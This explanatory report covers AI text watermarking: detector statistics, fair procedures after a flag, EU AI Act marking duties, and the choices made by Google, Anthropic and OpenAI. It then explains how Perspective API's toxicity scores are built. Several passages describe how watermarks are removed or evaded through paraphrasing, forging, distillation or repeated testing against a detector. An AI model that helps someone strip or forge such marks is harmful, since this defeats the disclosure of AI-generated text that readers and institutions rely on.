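The watermark also doesn't always come directly from the provider's model. Tamim and Khan point to research on distillation, which trains one model on another's output and can pass on traces of the watermark. Someone could also forge the watermark. Because Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, a flag can't show whether the student, a tutor or a co-author used Claude.

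In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp (2026) summarises an argument made with three colleagues that even a perfect detector's results might correlate poorly with a person's intellectual contribution. The argument is persuasive for academic papers, where the ideas and evidence matter more than who chose the words, but less so for language exams, which test the ability to choose words.

### Separating permitted help from prohibited help

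Xie and colleagues propose comparing a submission with essays that received the permitted kind of help. The teacher collects past essays, has a watermarked model edit them as the rules allow, and scores the results. If k of the n edited essays have a watermark signal at least as strong as the new submission's, the submission's p-value is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

If three of 200 comparison essays have a signal at least as strong as the submission's, the p-value is 4/201, or 2%. A teacher using a 5% threshold would look into that submission. With only 15 comparison essays, the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or 6.3%, so the method could not flag any submission at that threshold.

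In the simulations, this kept false positives near or below 5% on average. When the rules allowed only grammar correction, it caught nearly every case in which a model had expanded the student's draft into a finished essay. When the teacher had 30 comparison essays, it caught fewer than half of the essays in which the model had also reworked awkward sentences. Help beyond what the teacher permits becomes harder to detect as the teacher permits more.

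The comparison essays also have to come from students similar to those being tested. Models made more corrections to non-native speakers' essays, which strengthened the watermark. With 385 comparison essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers, the false-positive rate for non-native speakers was 12.7%. Giving more weight to scores typical of non-native speakers reduced the rate to 6.4–9.7%, depending on the weighting method.

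This approach tests something more useful than whether an essay contains any watermark, but a teacher would need to know which model the students used. It also depends on the new essays resembling the old ones, an assumption that failed in Dao and colleagues' tests. The method is therefore better suited to deciding which students to talk to than which to punish.

### Why a negative result shows little

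A negative result is weak evidence of human authorship because AI text can get one for many reasons. The passage may be too short, or someone may have edited, paraphrased or translated it. It may come from a model that doesn't watermark its text or that uses another provider's key. Anthropic also warns that several older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

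Suppose that 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and that half of those came from the provider whose detector the school uses. The detector finds 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 8 of the 800 human essays. Of the 912 essays without a flag, 120 are AI-written. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written from 20% to 13%. If editing reduces the detector's true-positive rate from 80% to 17%, the chance falls only to 19%.

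*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that a watermark can provide evidence that text is AI-generated, but its absence can't verify that a human wrote it. A school therefore shouldn't treat a negative result as proof of honesty, or ask an accused student to produce a negative result.

### The case for using watermarks as evidence

A watermark test can provide strong evidence about a long, unedited text. With the stricter cutoff described earlier, 1,000-token passages and an average key, 99.7% of SynthID-Text flags would be correct even if only 1% of texts had the watermark. With a worse key that had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 65% of flags would be correct.

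Nemecek and colleagues explain that the bias of some style-based detectors against non-native English speakers doesn't transfer directly to this test, because the test doesn't judge style. A non-native speaker who writes without AI should face no extra risk of being flagged, but one who uses permitted AI help with grammar may.

A flag is most useful when it contradicts a specific claim. If an author signs a statement that no AI tool was used on a manuscript, a strong watermark is evidence against the statement, regardless of who had the ideas. Earp accepts that even imperfect evidence may help investigators examine undisclosed AI use. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, expects that watermarks could become part of the evidence in authorship disputes.

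Several texts from one source can provide more evidence than a single text. If someone writes twelve comments without AI and the detector has a 1% false positive rate, the chance that it flags two or more of them is about 0.6%. This assumes the errors are independent, so an investigator should check that the comments don't share a signature or other repeated wording.

### Would the evidence satisfy a court?

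Tamim and Khan tried to answer this with a forensic-readiness score. It has twelve criteria, each worth up to five points:

- Technical: repeatability, robustness, detectability and quantifiability.
- Legal: reliability, peer review, a known error rate and testability.
- Operational: accessibility, efficiency, documentation and independence.

A method must score at least 40 of the 60 points and pass three gates to count as conditionally ready. Its error rates must be documented and independently computable, its results must be repeatable, and attacks must raise the detection score in fewer than 20% of cases.

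SynthID-Text passed the gates but scored 35. It received no points for quantifiability because the threshold test described earlier was too harsh. Full marks there would have brought its total to exactly 40. A red-green method called Unigram did score 40, even though its detector missed 83% of watermarked texts and paraphrasing removed every watermark the detector had found. Tamim and Khan conclude that a useless method can still score well.

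Nemecek and colleagues' assessment of SynthID-Text against the Daubert factors, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence, is more informative. SynthID-Text passed on testability and peer review, partly met the test of general acceptance, and failed on known error rates and controlling standards. The study covered only short passages, but the two failures also apply to deployed detectors. They found that no provider had published its detector's calibration and that no agreed testing protocol existed.

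Tamim and Khan also imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases a flagged text in court and points out that the watermark is gone. This would show that a negative result proves little, but it wouldn't weaken the positive result, because paraphrasing a copy doesn't change the original's score.

### Who gets caught

A detector can flag people who use AI openly more often than people who hide it. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 students, 100 openly use Claude to translate their own drafts, which the rules allow. Another 100 cheat by submitting essays that Claude wrote and that they ran through an unwatermarked paraphrasing tool. The other 800 use no AI. If the detector flags 80% of the translations, 5% of the paraphrased essays and 1% of the work done without AI, it will produce 80 flags for permitted use, 5 for cheating and 8 for students who used no AI, so only about one flag in nineteen would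 be for cheating.

Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiety* warns that if people treat watermark detection as the authoritative test for AI use, technically skilled users will find it even easier to escape suspicion. Willison (2024) adds that a determined cheat can choose a model without a watermark.

These are strong objections to punishing people for a flag alone, but weaker ones to using a flag to check whether someone disclosed AI use, because the 100 students who openly translated their drafts would already have disclosed it. A disclosure rule still won't catch skilled evaders, so a school that cares about unaided writing needs another way to assess it, such as supervised work.

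### Handling a flag fairly

Whoever receives a flag should treat it as a reason to ask questions. The following procedure suits a school or publisher, and its first step comes before any testing.

1. Tell writers which uses of AI are allowed, which they must disclose and what will happen after a flag. "No AI" is too vague if the institution accepts grammar checkers or translation tools.

2. Save the exact text and record the detector's version, score, threshold and number of scored tokens. If the detector returns only a verdict, ask the provider for the score. Running the same detector again on the same text adds no evidence, because it should return the same score.

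3. Check the length after removing quotations, references and assignment instructions. Don't build an accusation on a passage of fewer than about 200 scored tokens. This is a cautious working limit, and a longer text can still give a misleading result.

4. Find out whether the provider measured false positives with the current key on this kind of text, including work by similar writers. If it didn't, the advertised rate may not apply. Use the stricter cutoff described earlier for any result that could support a penalty.

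5. Look for evidence that bears on the suspected breach, such as drafts, notes, version history and sources. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* describes keystroke records as promising, because pasting or copying out a finished text looks different from composing one. A missing history isn't proof of cheating, since the writer may have worked on paper or in another program.

6. Show the writer the result and its known error rates before making an allegation. Ask how they produced the text and which tools they used, and give them time to find drafts. If their account describes permitted use and fits the other evidence, close the case.

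7. Have someone who didn't raise the concern decide whether the writer broke a specific rule. Allow an appeal that doesn't rely only on the company that supplied the detector. Nemecek and colleagues note that a wrongly flagged person can otherwise challenge the result only through that company's own tools.

If the flag is still the only evidence after these steps, the institution shouldn't impose a penalty. Even a very strong score can't show whether the writer asked Claude for an essay or for a translation of their own work.

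## Marking text under the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, to mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-altered. Article 50(4) requires deployers, who use an AI system for more than personal purposes, to tell readers when AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are exempt from this duty if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

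In the library example, the chatbot's provider has to watermark the draft comment. The resident who posts it doesn't have to label it because the use is personal, and neither does the newspaper, because it only hosts the comment. If the newspaper's staff used a chatbot to write an article about the council's plan, the newspaper would be a deployer and would have to label the article unless an editor reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. The chatbot's provider would have to mark the text either way.

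These definitions come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the Act but don't bind the courts. The Commission approved their content on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. The article may still carry a watermark, but readers can't see it.

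Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, and that deadline has now passed. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider outside the EU also has to comply if people use its system's output in the EU, although unforeseeable use alone shouldn't bring it under the rules.

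### Which text needs a mark

The European Commission excludes several kinds of output from the marking duty:

- source code, including the comments inside it
- single words, image captions and other very short sequences
- messages between machines that no person sees
- an AI agent's intermediate reasoning

The marking duty covers text that mixes human and AI writing, but it doesn't apply to systems that assist with standard editing or leave the user's text and its meaning substantially unchanged.

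Because code is excluded, a coding assistant's program needs no mark, but the explanation below it probably does. The law firm William Fry expects separate documentation and explanatory text to count as ordinary text, and warns providers not to assume a blanket exemption. The exclusion also removes one of the hardest cases for watermark detection, but worked answers to mathematics problems are nearly as hard and are not excluded.

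### What the Code of Practice requires for text

The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't specify a method. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published on 10 June 2026, gives the details, with different rules for text in a file and text on its own.

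| Output | Marks a signatory must add |
|---|---|
| Free-form text of up to 200 tokens | None |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | Watermark |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Signed metadata, plus a watermark unless the text is very short |

Most content needs two layers of marking because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata. The watermark is enough when a chatbot displays the library comment on screen, but if the chatbot also offers the comment as a Word document, the file needs signed metadata.

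At 204 tokens, the library comment is just over the 200-token limit, so it must be watermarked. Detection is not necessarily dependable at that length. In the tests described earlier, detection rates for unedited prose of about this length ranged from 39% to 92%.

A provider may also keep a log of its output, like the archive Aaronson considered, to help identify disputed text, but a log alone doesn't satisfy the Code.

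Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups must get free access with no volume limit.

If the general public may see the content, they must normally have access to a detector. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because unreliable results could mislead people. Providers may limit those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, but only until better detectors become the state of the art.

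A detector's report must explain its result clearly and, where possible, identify the kind of mark it found. Users must be able to download a signed copy with a timestamp and a hash, which works as a fingerprint of the submitted text. This would help the school or publisher in the previous section prove which text it tested. The service must delete the text immediately after the test. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks, so a provider can't simply discard the old key when it changes its watermarking key.

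By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable in at least one of these ways:

- a standard access method that can send a text to the relevant detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that other signatories can join
- another method that works comparably well

The newspaper might then need only one check for the library comment, but interoperability won't open the detectors to the public.

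### Who has signed

Signing is optional, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that chooses another method has to prove to national authorities that the method is adequate, and the Commission warns that different authorities would assess such methods individually. Signatories avoid some of that uncertainty, but signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

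The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese developers of widely used open models, aren't on the list. They still have to comply with the Act for any system they offer in the EU, and so does a company that builds a product on one of their models.

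### No required error rate

The Code requires "low error rates" without giving a number. Signatories must test their detectors on text of different lengths and subjects, both with and without their watermark. They must also test the detectors against common changes, including synonym replacement, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark.

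These requirements would expose some serious faults. For example, a provider that tested its detector on court opinions and company emails should notice the high false-positive rates that Dao and colleagues found with a trained Bayesian detector. But the provider can choose its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and the Code doesn't require it to publish the results. Two companies could both call their detectors reliable even if one accepted a false-positive rate of 1% and the other 0.01%.

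There is a case for not setting a minimum detection rate at this stage, because a single rate for all text would be either too low for long essays or impossible to meet for short, predictable answers. The Code could still have required each provider to publish its error rates by length and kind of text, so that a newspaper could judge whether a detector suited its reader comments.

### Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT in December 2026

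The main providers have made different choices about where to add watermarks and whether developers can decline them.

| Product | Watermark | Where it applies | Default | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | SynthID-Text | Gemini chatbot, reported in 2024 | On | No details in Google's signing statement |
| Claude | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide, including the API | On | Private preview |
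| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | EU, from October 2026 | On for eligible users | By application |
| OpenAI API | textGrain | Worldwide, for selected models | Off | By application |

Google's SynthID-Text was marking Gemini's answers almost two years before the law applied. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) observes that many people objected to Anthropic's watermark even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) promotes SynthID as a transparency tool but doesn't explain who can test Gemini's text for the watermark.

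Anthropic marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It lists 19 supported models, and the earlier warning about changed sampling settings applies to six of them, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's free public checker works only on files with signed metadata. The company's text detector is available to the expert groups named in the Code and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output.

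OpenAI announced its plans on 5 October 2026. According to Rijo, it would add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, for free and paid accounts. API customers anywhere can switch it on for selected models. OpenAI also said it was working with cloud companies on marking and planned to open-source the technology. Its detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. OpenAI has a separate public tool for images, audio files and PDFs, but not for text pasted from a chat window.

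Where a provider applies watermarks affects what a negative result means. If people in Dublin and Boston both use Claude to draft comments on a library closure, both drafts should carry a watermark. If they use ChatGPT, only the Dublin draft would be expected to have one. An editor who doesn't know where the writer was therefore learns less from a negative result on OpenAI's detector.

OpenAI's API also leaves customers to decide whether to mark text, because watermarking is off by default. A European company can build a chatbot on the API and release unmarked text by leaving the setting off. Anthropic's customers get the watermark automatically, whether or not the law requires it for their products.

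### Who should be able to check?

Critics object that a watermark gives people little transparency if they can't test for it. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because a detector can read a mark that people looking at the text can't see.

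The law partly supports this criticism. The European Commission states that marking isn't enough without a means of detection, and that detection must be available to people who may see the content. Yet the Commission has accepted a Code that lets providers deny most of those people access to text detectors. This exception has no end date, though it would be easier to defend as a temporary measure.

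A second problem, raised by ArentFox Schiff, is that only the provider with the secret key can run the test, so nobody else can independently confirm the result. Giving experts access to the detector doesn't solve this, because a fact-checker who submits a text to Anthropic's detector still has to trust Anthropic's threshold and calibration.

OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The risk is real, because many people would use an open detector to check a particular student, colleague or writer without knowing how little a single flag can prove. Open access could also let cheats keep paraphrasing and testing a text until the detector stopped flagging it.

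This is a good argument against a public tool that answers only yes or no, but not against outside scrutiny. Providers could publish error rates for different kinds of text, or give independent auditors the test material that Nemecek and colleagues asked for, without letting the public run the detector on other people's writing. If both the detector and its error rates stay private, outsiders cannot judge whether the risk of misleading results justifies the restriction.

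Google's Massin argues more broadly that more rules could conflict with the EU's aim of simplification, and that overlapping labels and disclosures could confuse readers. The concern about confusion applies mainly to the visible labels under Article 50(4), since an invisible watermark adds no clutter to a page. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject another complaint, that watermarks make AI writing worse. The large Gemini trial described earlier supports the experts' view for ordinary chats.

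### An audit with limits on errors

In *Watermarking* (October 2026), Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri propose a way to make providers' claims easier to check. Each provider would publish a certificate before release, issue a signed report for every test and recalibrate when its system changes. The certificate would list the languages, subjects, text lengths and amounts of editing for which the provider had measured the detector's errors, including cases where the detector performed badly.

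Each test would compare a text's score with two sets of examples, one watermarked and one not. Suppose the provider has 999 comments of each kind, similar in language and length to the library comment. It calculates two p-values:

p₀ = (1 + unwatermarked examples scoring at least as high) / 1,000

p₁ = (1 + watermarked examples scoring no higher) / 1,000

A small p₀ means the score would be unusual for text without a watermark, and a small p₁ means it would be unusual for text with one. Delbianco and colleagues use cutoffs of 1% for p₀ and 10% for p₁ because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed watermark. The table shows three possible results, with invented counts.

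| Unwatermarked examples scoring at least as high | Watermarked examples scoring no higher | p₀ | p₁ | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 299 | 0.5% | 30% | Watermark supported |
| 39 | 149 | 4% | 15% | Inconclusive |
| 399 | 19 | 40% | 2% | Watermark not supported |

A score can also be unusual for both groups, for example after a change to the model. The report would again be inconclusive, with a warning to investigate.

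If future texts resemble the examples, at most 1% of unwatermarked texts will get the first verdict and at most 10% of watermarked texts will get the last. These limits hold on average over possible sets of examples. With 500 examples of each kind, the actual rate for a 1% target would typically vary by about 0.4 percentage points from set to set. The provider needs at least 99 unwatermarked examples to use a 1% cutoff.

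Delbianco and colleagues tested the method on a simulated tournament watermark with one layer. After a tenth of the tokens were randomly replaced, the detector found evidence of a watermark in 24% of watermarked 200-token texts and 90% of 3,200-token texts. Results for most of the other 200-token texts were inconclusive. Meta's editing test on textGrain showed that real systems can do better than this simple simulation.

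The simulation also revealed an error that an auditor could look for. Tokens whose evidence is damaged by editing dilute the score, because the detector can't distinguish them from intact ones. A provider might overlook this and count only the intact tokens, which would overestimate how much editing the watermark can withstand. For texts of 4,000 tokens, this error would put the limit for reliable detection at 36% of the tokens replaced, when the real limit was 20%.

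The method's main weakness is that the tester has to choose the right comparison group. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens but compared the edited texts with unedited examples, the detector wrongly reported "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of watermarked texts, instead of the intended 10%. They recommend stating the expected amount of editing in advance and treating anything outside it as inconclusive. That works in a laboratory, but a newspaper rarely knows how much someone edited a comment before posting it.

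The 1% limit on false accusations is therefore more useful than the 10% limit on missed watermarks, though it too depends on suitable examples. The certificate would be voluntary and have no official status under EU law. It would still improve on the Code, which requires signed results but not the error rates needed to interpret them.

Delbianco and colleagues also point out that providers have an incentive to leave their detectors unreliable, because a provider can justify restricting access to a poor detector but could have to open a better one to the public. Regulators can counter this because signatories must give them documentation and detector access on request. A regulator could run the same tests on several providers' detectors and publish the results.

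### Steps for a company building on another firm's model

If the newspaper launches a chatbot under its own name to answer questions about local news, using a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it becomes a provider. It can rely on the model developer's watermark, but it remains responsible for showing that the chatbot complies.

1. Identify each role. The newspaper is a provider of its chatbot and a deployer when its journalists use AI to write articles. As the chatbot's provider, it must also make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

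2. List everything the product generates. Separate ordinary answers from code, very short labels and messages between machines, and record the reason for each exclusion. Don't assume that a summary or explanation is exempt because the rest of the output is code.

3. Switch the watermark on and check the settings. With OpenAI's API, this means choosing a supported model and opting in. With an older Claude model, it may mean keeping the default temperature, top-p and top-k. For an open model, the newspaper could use SynthID-Text from the Transformers library with its own key.

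4. Test the text that users receive, not just the model's first answer. If a second model translates or rewrites the answer, it may remove the watermark. Ask the model developer for its test results, then measure detection on the product's usual subjects and lengths.

5. Add signed metadata to downloadable files. Claude adds it to supported files that it creates, but a PDF that the newspaper's own software makes from Claude's text won't get it automatically.

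6. Arrange detection before launch. Apply for access to the model developer's detector, and find out whether readers and outside experts can use it. If access is limited to experts, explain how they can apply and what a result can show. A newspaper that signs the Code also needs an interoperability method by 2 February 2027.

7. Decide whether to sign the Code. If the newspaper doesn't sign, it should compare its measures with the Code's and document why any alternatives are adequate. In either case, it should keep its test results and repeat the tests after a change to the model, watermark or detector.

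8. Handle published articles separately. A watermark in an AI-written news article doesn't replace the label for readers. If the newspaper relies on the editorial exception, it should record who reviewed the article and who took responsibility for publishing it.

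## How Perspective API scores toxicity

Perspective API, Jigsaw's classifier for online comments, works in 18 languages. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and their meaning depends on how Jigsaw defined toxicity and trained the models.

### What counts as toxic

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition concerns a comment's effect on the conversation, not its truth. For example, a polite comment that misstates a library's running costs isn't toxic, but a comment that calls the council leader an idiot probably is, even if it gets the costs right.

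Toxicity is the main attribute, which is Perspective's word for a quality that it scores. Developers can also request more specific ones.

| Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful or aggressive comments |
| Insult | Insulting or inflammatory remarks about a person or group |
| Threat | An intention to hurt a person or group |
| Identity attack | Hatred of people because of their identity |
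| Profanity | Swearing and obscene language |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or body parts |

Each attribute has its own score, and the scores don't add up to the toxicity score. The severe toxicity attribute responds less to friendly swearing. In an example from Discourse, a forum program with a Perspective plug-in, the standard toxicity model at the default settings would flag an affectionate message containing a swear word, but the severe model would not.

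*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes a second group of attributes, based on 16 million comments that The New York Times had moderated since 2007. Some, such as "incoherent" and "unsubstantial", have little to do with abuse. Another, "likely to reject", predicts whether the newspaper's moderators would have rejected a comment, so a site that uses it applies the standards of one American newspaper. Jigsaw calls these attributes experimental and discourages their use on live sites.

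### From comment to score

Suppose a reader replies to the library comment with two sentences, one of them rude. The newspaper's software could send this request:

```json
{
  "comment": {
    "text": "Only an idiot would close this library. The council should publish its costs."
  },
  "languages": ["en"],
  "requestedAttributes": {"TOXICITY": {}, "INSULT": {}},
  "spanAnnotations": true,
  "doNotStore": true
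}
```

If the developer doesn't specify a language, the service tries to detect it and returns an error if it doesn't support that language. The last line of the request tells the service not to store the comment, which it may otherwise do for debugging, according to Google's technical specification. Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google, whose 2022 model appears below, also used stored comments as training data.

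The service selects a model for the language and returns a summary score for each attribute. The `spanAnnotations` setting also requests scores for parts of the comment, usually sentences, where the model can provide them. These scores are invented:

| Part of the comment | Character positions | Toxicity | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole comment | – | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| First sentence | 0–39 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
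| Second sentence | 40–77 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A moderator can then go straight to the first sentence, which helps more when a comment has twenty sentences than when it has two.

Requests can also include the article and the parent comment, but the models don't use them, according to Jigsaw's documentation as reproduced by ModsysML, a moderation tool. The reply "You would say that" therefore gets the same score whether it follows a joke or an account of a bereavement.

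### Why the score is a share of readers

Jigsaw had between three and ten paid raters read each training comment and mark whether it was toxic. The share who said yes became the training target, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic had a target of 0.6.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, tested this approach on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. They collected at least ten ratings for each of about 116,000 comments and trained models on two kinds of target. One was the majority verdict, so a comment that seven of ten raters called an attack counted as 1. The other was the share of raters who called it an attack, in this case 0.7. For their best type of model, training on the share raised the rank correlation between the scores and the raters' votes from 0.59 to 0.68. It even made the model slightly better at predicting the majority verdict, probably because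 the share distinguishes a 6–4 vote from a unanimous one.

The training formula explains why the output is an estimate of the share. If y is the share of raters who called a comment toxic and s is the model's score, the penalty for that comment is

−y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

The cross-entropy penalty is smallest when the model's score equals the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If that share is 0.8, a score of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.50 and a score of 0.99 has a penalty of 0.93, so overconfidence increases the penalty. If Jigsaw had trained the model on majority verdicts, the right score for the same comment would be close to 1.

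The target for a single comment is a rough measurement. If 80% of all readers would call a comment toxic, three raters will all call it toxic about half the time, giving it a target of 1 instead of 0.8. These errors tend to average out over millions of comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jigsaw also used isotonic regression to adjust the finished model's scores to match the observed shares. This method changes the scores without reversing their order.

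### What a score of 0.8 means

*Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) notes that Jigsaw's documentation uses "You are an idiot" as an example. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic.

Perspective API's toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the comment is 80% toxic, or that it is worse than one that scores 0.6. For example, almost everyone may agree that "You are an idiot" is rude, while only half of readers recognise a veiled threat. The insult would then score higher even though the threat is more serious. The severe toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment *very* toxic, so it doesn't measure harm either.

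A score near 0.5 can mean either that readers would disagree about whether the comment is toxic, or that they would agree but the model can't reliably classify it as a friendly joke or an insult.

For languages with little forum data, Jigsaw machine-translated English comments that already had ratings. A score in one of those languages may therefore partly reflect how raters reacted to the English originals.

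*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with the views of 17,280 people in the United States, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. A comment counted as toxic if the median of its five ratings was "moderately toxic" or higher. Only 51% of comments with scores of 0.9 or more counted as toxic, and 37% of those with scores between 0.8 and 0.9. If a score of 0.9 meant that nine in ten readers would object to a comment, the median of five ratings would almost always be on the toxic side.

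The stricter test explains part of the gap, because a comment that most people found "slightly toxic" counted as harmless. The sites also differed from the news and Wikipedia discussions in Perspective's training data. The researchers chose more comments from the score ranges where people disagreed most, but that can't explain a low figure within a single range. "Eight readers in ten" therefore reasonably describes what Jigsaw trained the model to predict, but a newspaper can't assume it holds for its own readers.

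### The models behind the scores

Early versions of Perspective represented each word as a list of numbers and fed these into a neural network. Jigsaw later trained models based on BERT, a larger type of language model that uses the whole comment to interpret each word. The BERT-based models were too slow for live comments, so Jigsaw used distillation, training a small "student" model to reproduce a large "teacher" model's scores.

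Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Distillation*, describe how Jigsaw did this for English:

1. Train a BERT model on more than 1.5 billion comments by hiding words and having it predict them.
2. Train it further on about 5 million comments with human ratings and 2 million examples meant to reduce bias.
3. Use this teacher to score 28 million more comments.
4. Train the student on those scores and on the teacher's own training examples.

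The student is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its filters respond to runs of two to six tokens, and it keeps only each filter's strongest response in the comment. This design is fast, and the student did slightly better than its teacher on comments similar to the training data.

The student did much worse on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. Its AUC, the probability that a random hateful sentence scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the teacher and 0.5 for chance. One of the largest gaps was on harmless sentences that negate a hateful phrase. The short filters may be the cause. For example, in "Nobody who has ever used this library would call the staff idiots", no run of six words contains both "nobody" and "idiots".

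*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model that replaced the separate models for each language. It has no fixed vocabulary and reads text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters. An unusual spelling such as "id1ot" still shares four of its five bytes with "idiot", whereas a conventional tokenizer might split it into unrelated pieces.

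Single bytes carry little meaning, so the model learns how to group them. At each position it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, gives each block size b a weight P, and adds up the blocks' representations X:

combined representation = Σ P_b X_b

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the text, so the model can weight long blocks more heavily in one place and short ones in another. It then averages neighbouring positions to halve the sequence length, which reduces computation in the remaining layers.

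Lees and colleagues first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, using 4.6 billion comments and messages along with web pages in many languages. They then trained it on 38 million rated comments, most of them in English. The table compares the larger of their two versions with the Perspective models in use at the time.

| Test | Existing Perspective, AUC | New model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
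| English | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Russian | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Comments that mix languages | 0.716 | 0.902 |

The new model was barely an improvement in English or Russian. Its large lead on mixed comments is partly due to the test, which included languages that Perspective didn't yet support. The main gain was support for more languages. On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw used the new model to add ten, including Arabic, Czech and Dutch. No earlier model had met Jigsaw's standards for these ten languages. Jigsaw kept the old models at that point for English and the other languages it already supported, so the 2022 paper's results don't necessarily describe the English scores that most studies used.

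### Choosing between 0.7 and 0.9

To compare two thresholds using hypothetical counts, suppose a newspaper's moderators label 1,000 past comments and decide that 100 break its rules on abuse.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive and flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Abusive but missed | 20 | 60 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Acceptable and not flagged | 855 | 895 |
| Precision | 64% | 89% |

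Both thresholds produce 65 errors, so overall accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 40 more abusive comments but also flags 40 more acceptable ones. If a moderator reads every flagged comment, a false flag takes perhaps half a minute to check, and 0.7 is the better choice. If the software rejects flagged comments automatically, each false flag blocks a comment from someone who followed the rules, so the newspaper may prefer 0.9.

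The choice of threshold also depends on the number of moderators. At these rates, a site that receives 11,000 comments a day would have 1,375 to review with a threshold of 0.7 and 495 with a threshold of 0.9.

Real results can be much worse than this example. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tested Perspective on 16,000 Reddit comments with five ratings each, which appear to come from the 2021 survey described above. At a threshold of 0.9, the toxicity score had 51% precision and, judging from the published figures, caught only about 16% of toxic comments. The severe toxicity score had 75% precision but caught about 1%. Precision on everyday Reddit traffic would probably be lower still, because the sample had a smaller share of harmless comments than the site does.

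The same researchers also checked how precision depended on who had posted the comment. Among comments with a severe toxicity score above 0.8, 72% were toxic if the account had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9, compared with 29% for other accounts. As with watermark flags, the same score is weaker evidence where real cases are rarer. A newspaper should therefore label a random sample of its own comments before choosing a threshold.

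### Moderation, warnings and training data

The safest use of the scores is to decide what moderators read first. Jigsaw suggests that a site with few moderators could publish comments below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large team could read everything and spend more time on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. Moderator, an open-source program listed on Jigsaw's *Research* page and used by The New York Times, lets staff select a range of scores and deal with all the comments in it at once. The 2021 survey also concluded that the scores suit ranking better than outright filtering.

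Sites can also warn people before they post. When a draft scores above a chosen threshold, Discourse's plug-in asks the writer to confirm before posting. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw was encouraged by results from the game League of Legends, where 92% of players changed their behaviour after automated warnings about abusive remarks. The game used a different system with different penalties, so this is weak evidence about newspaper comments.

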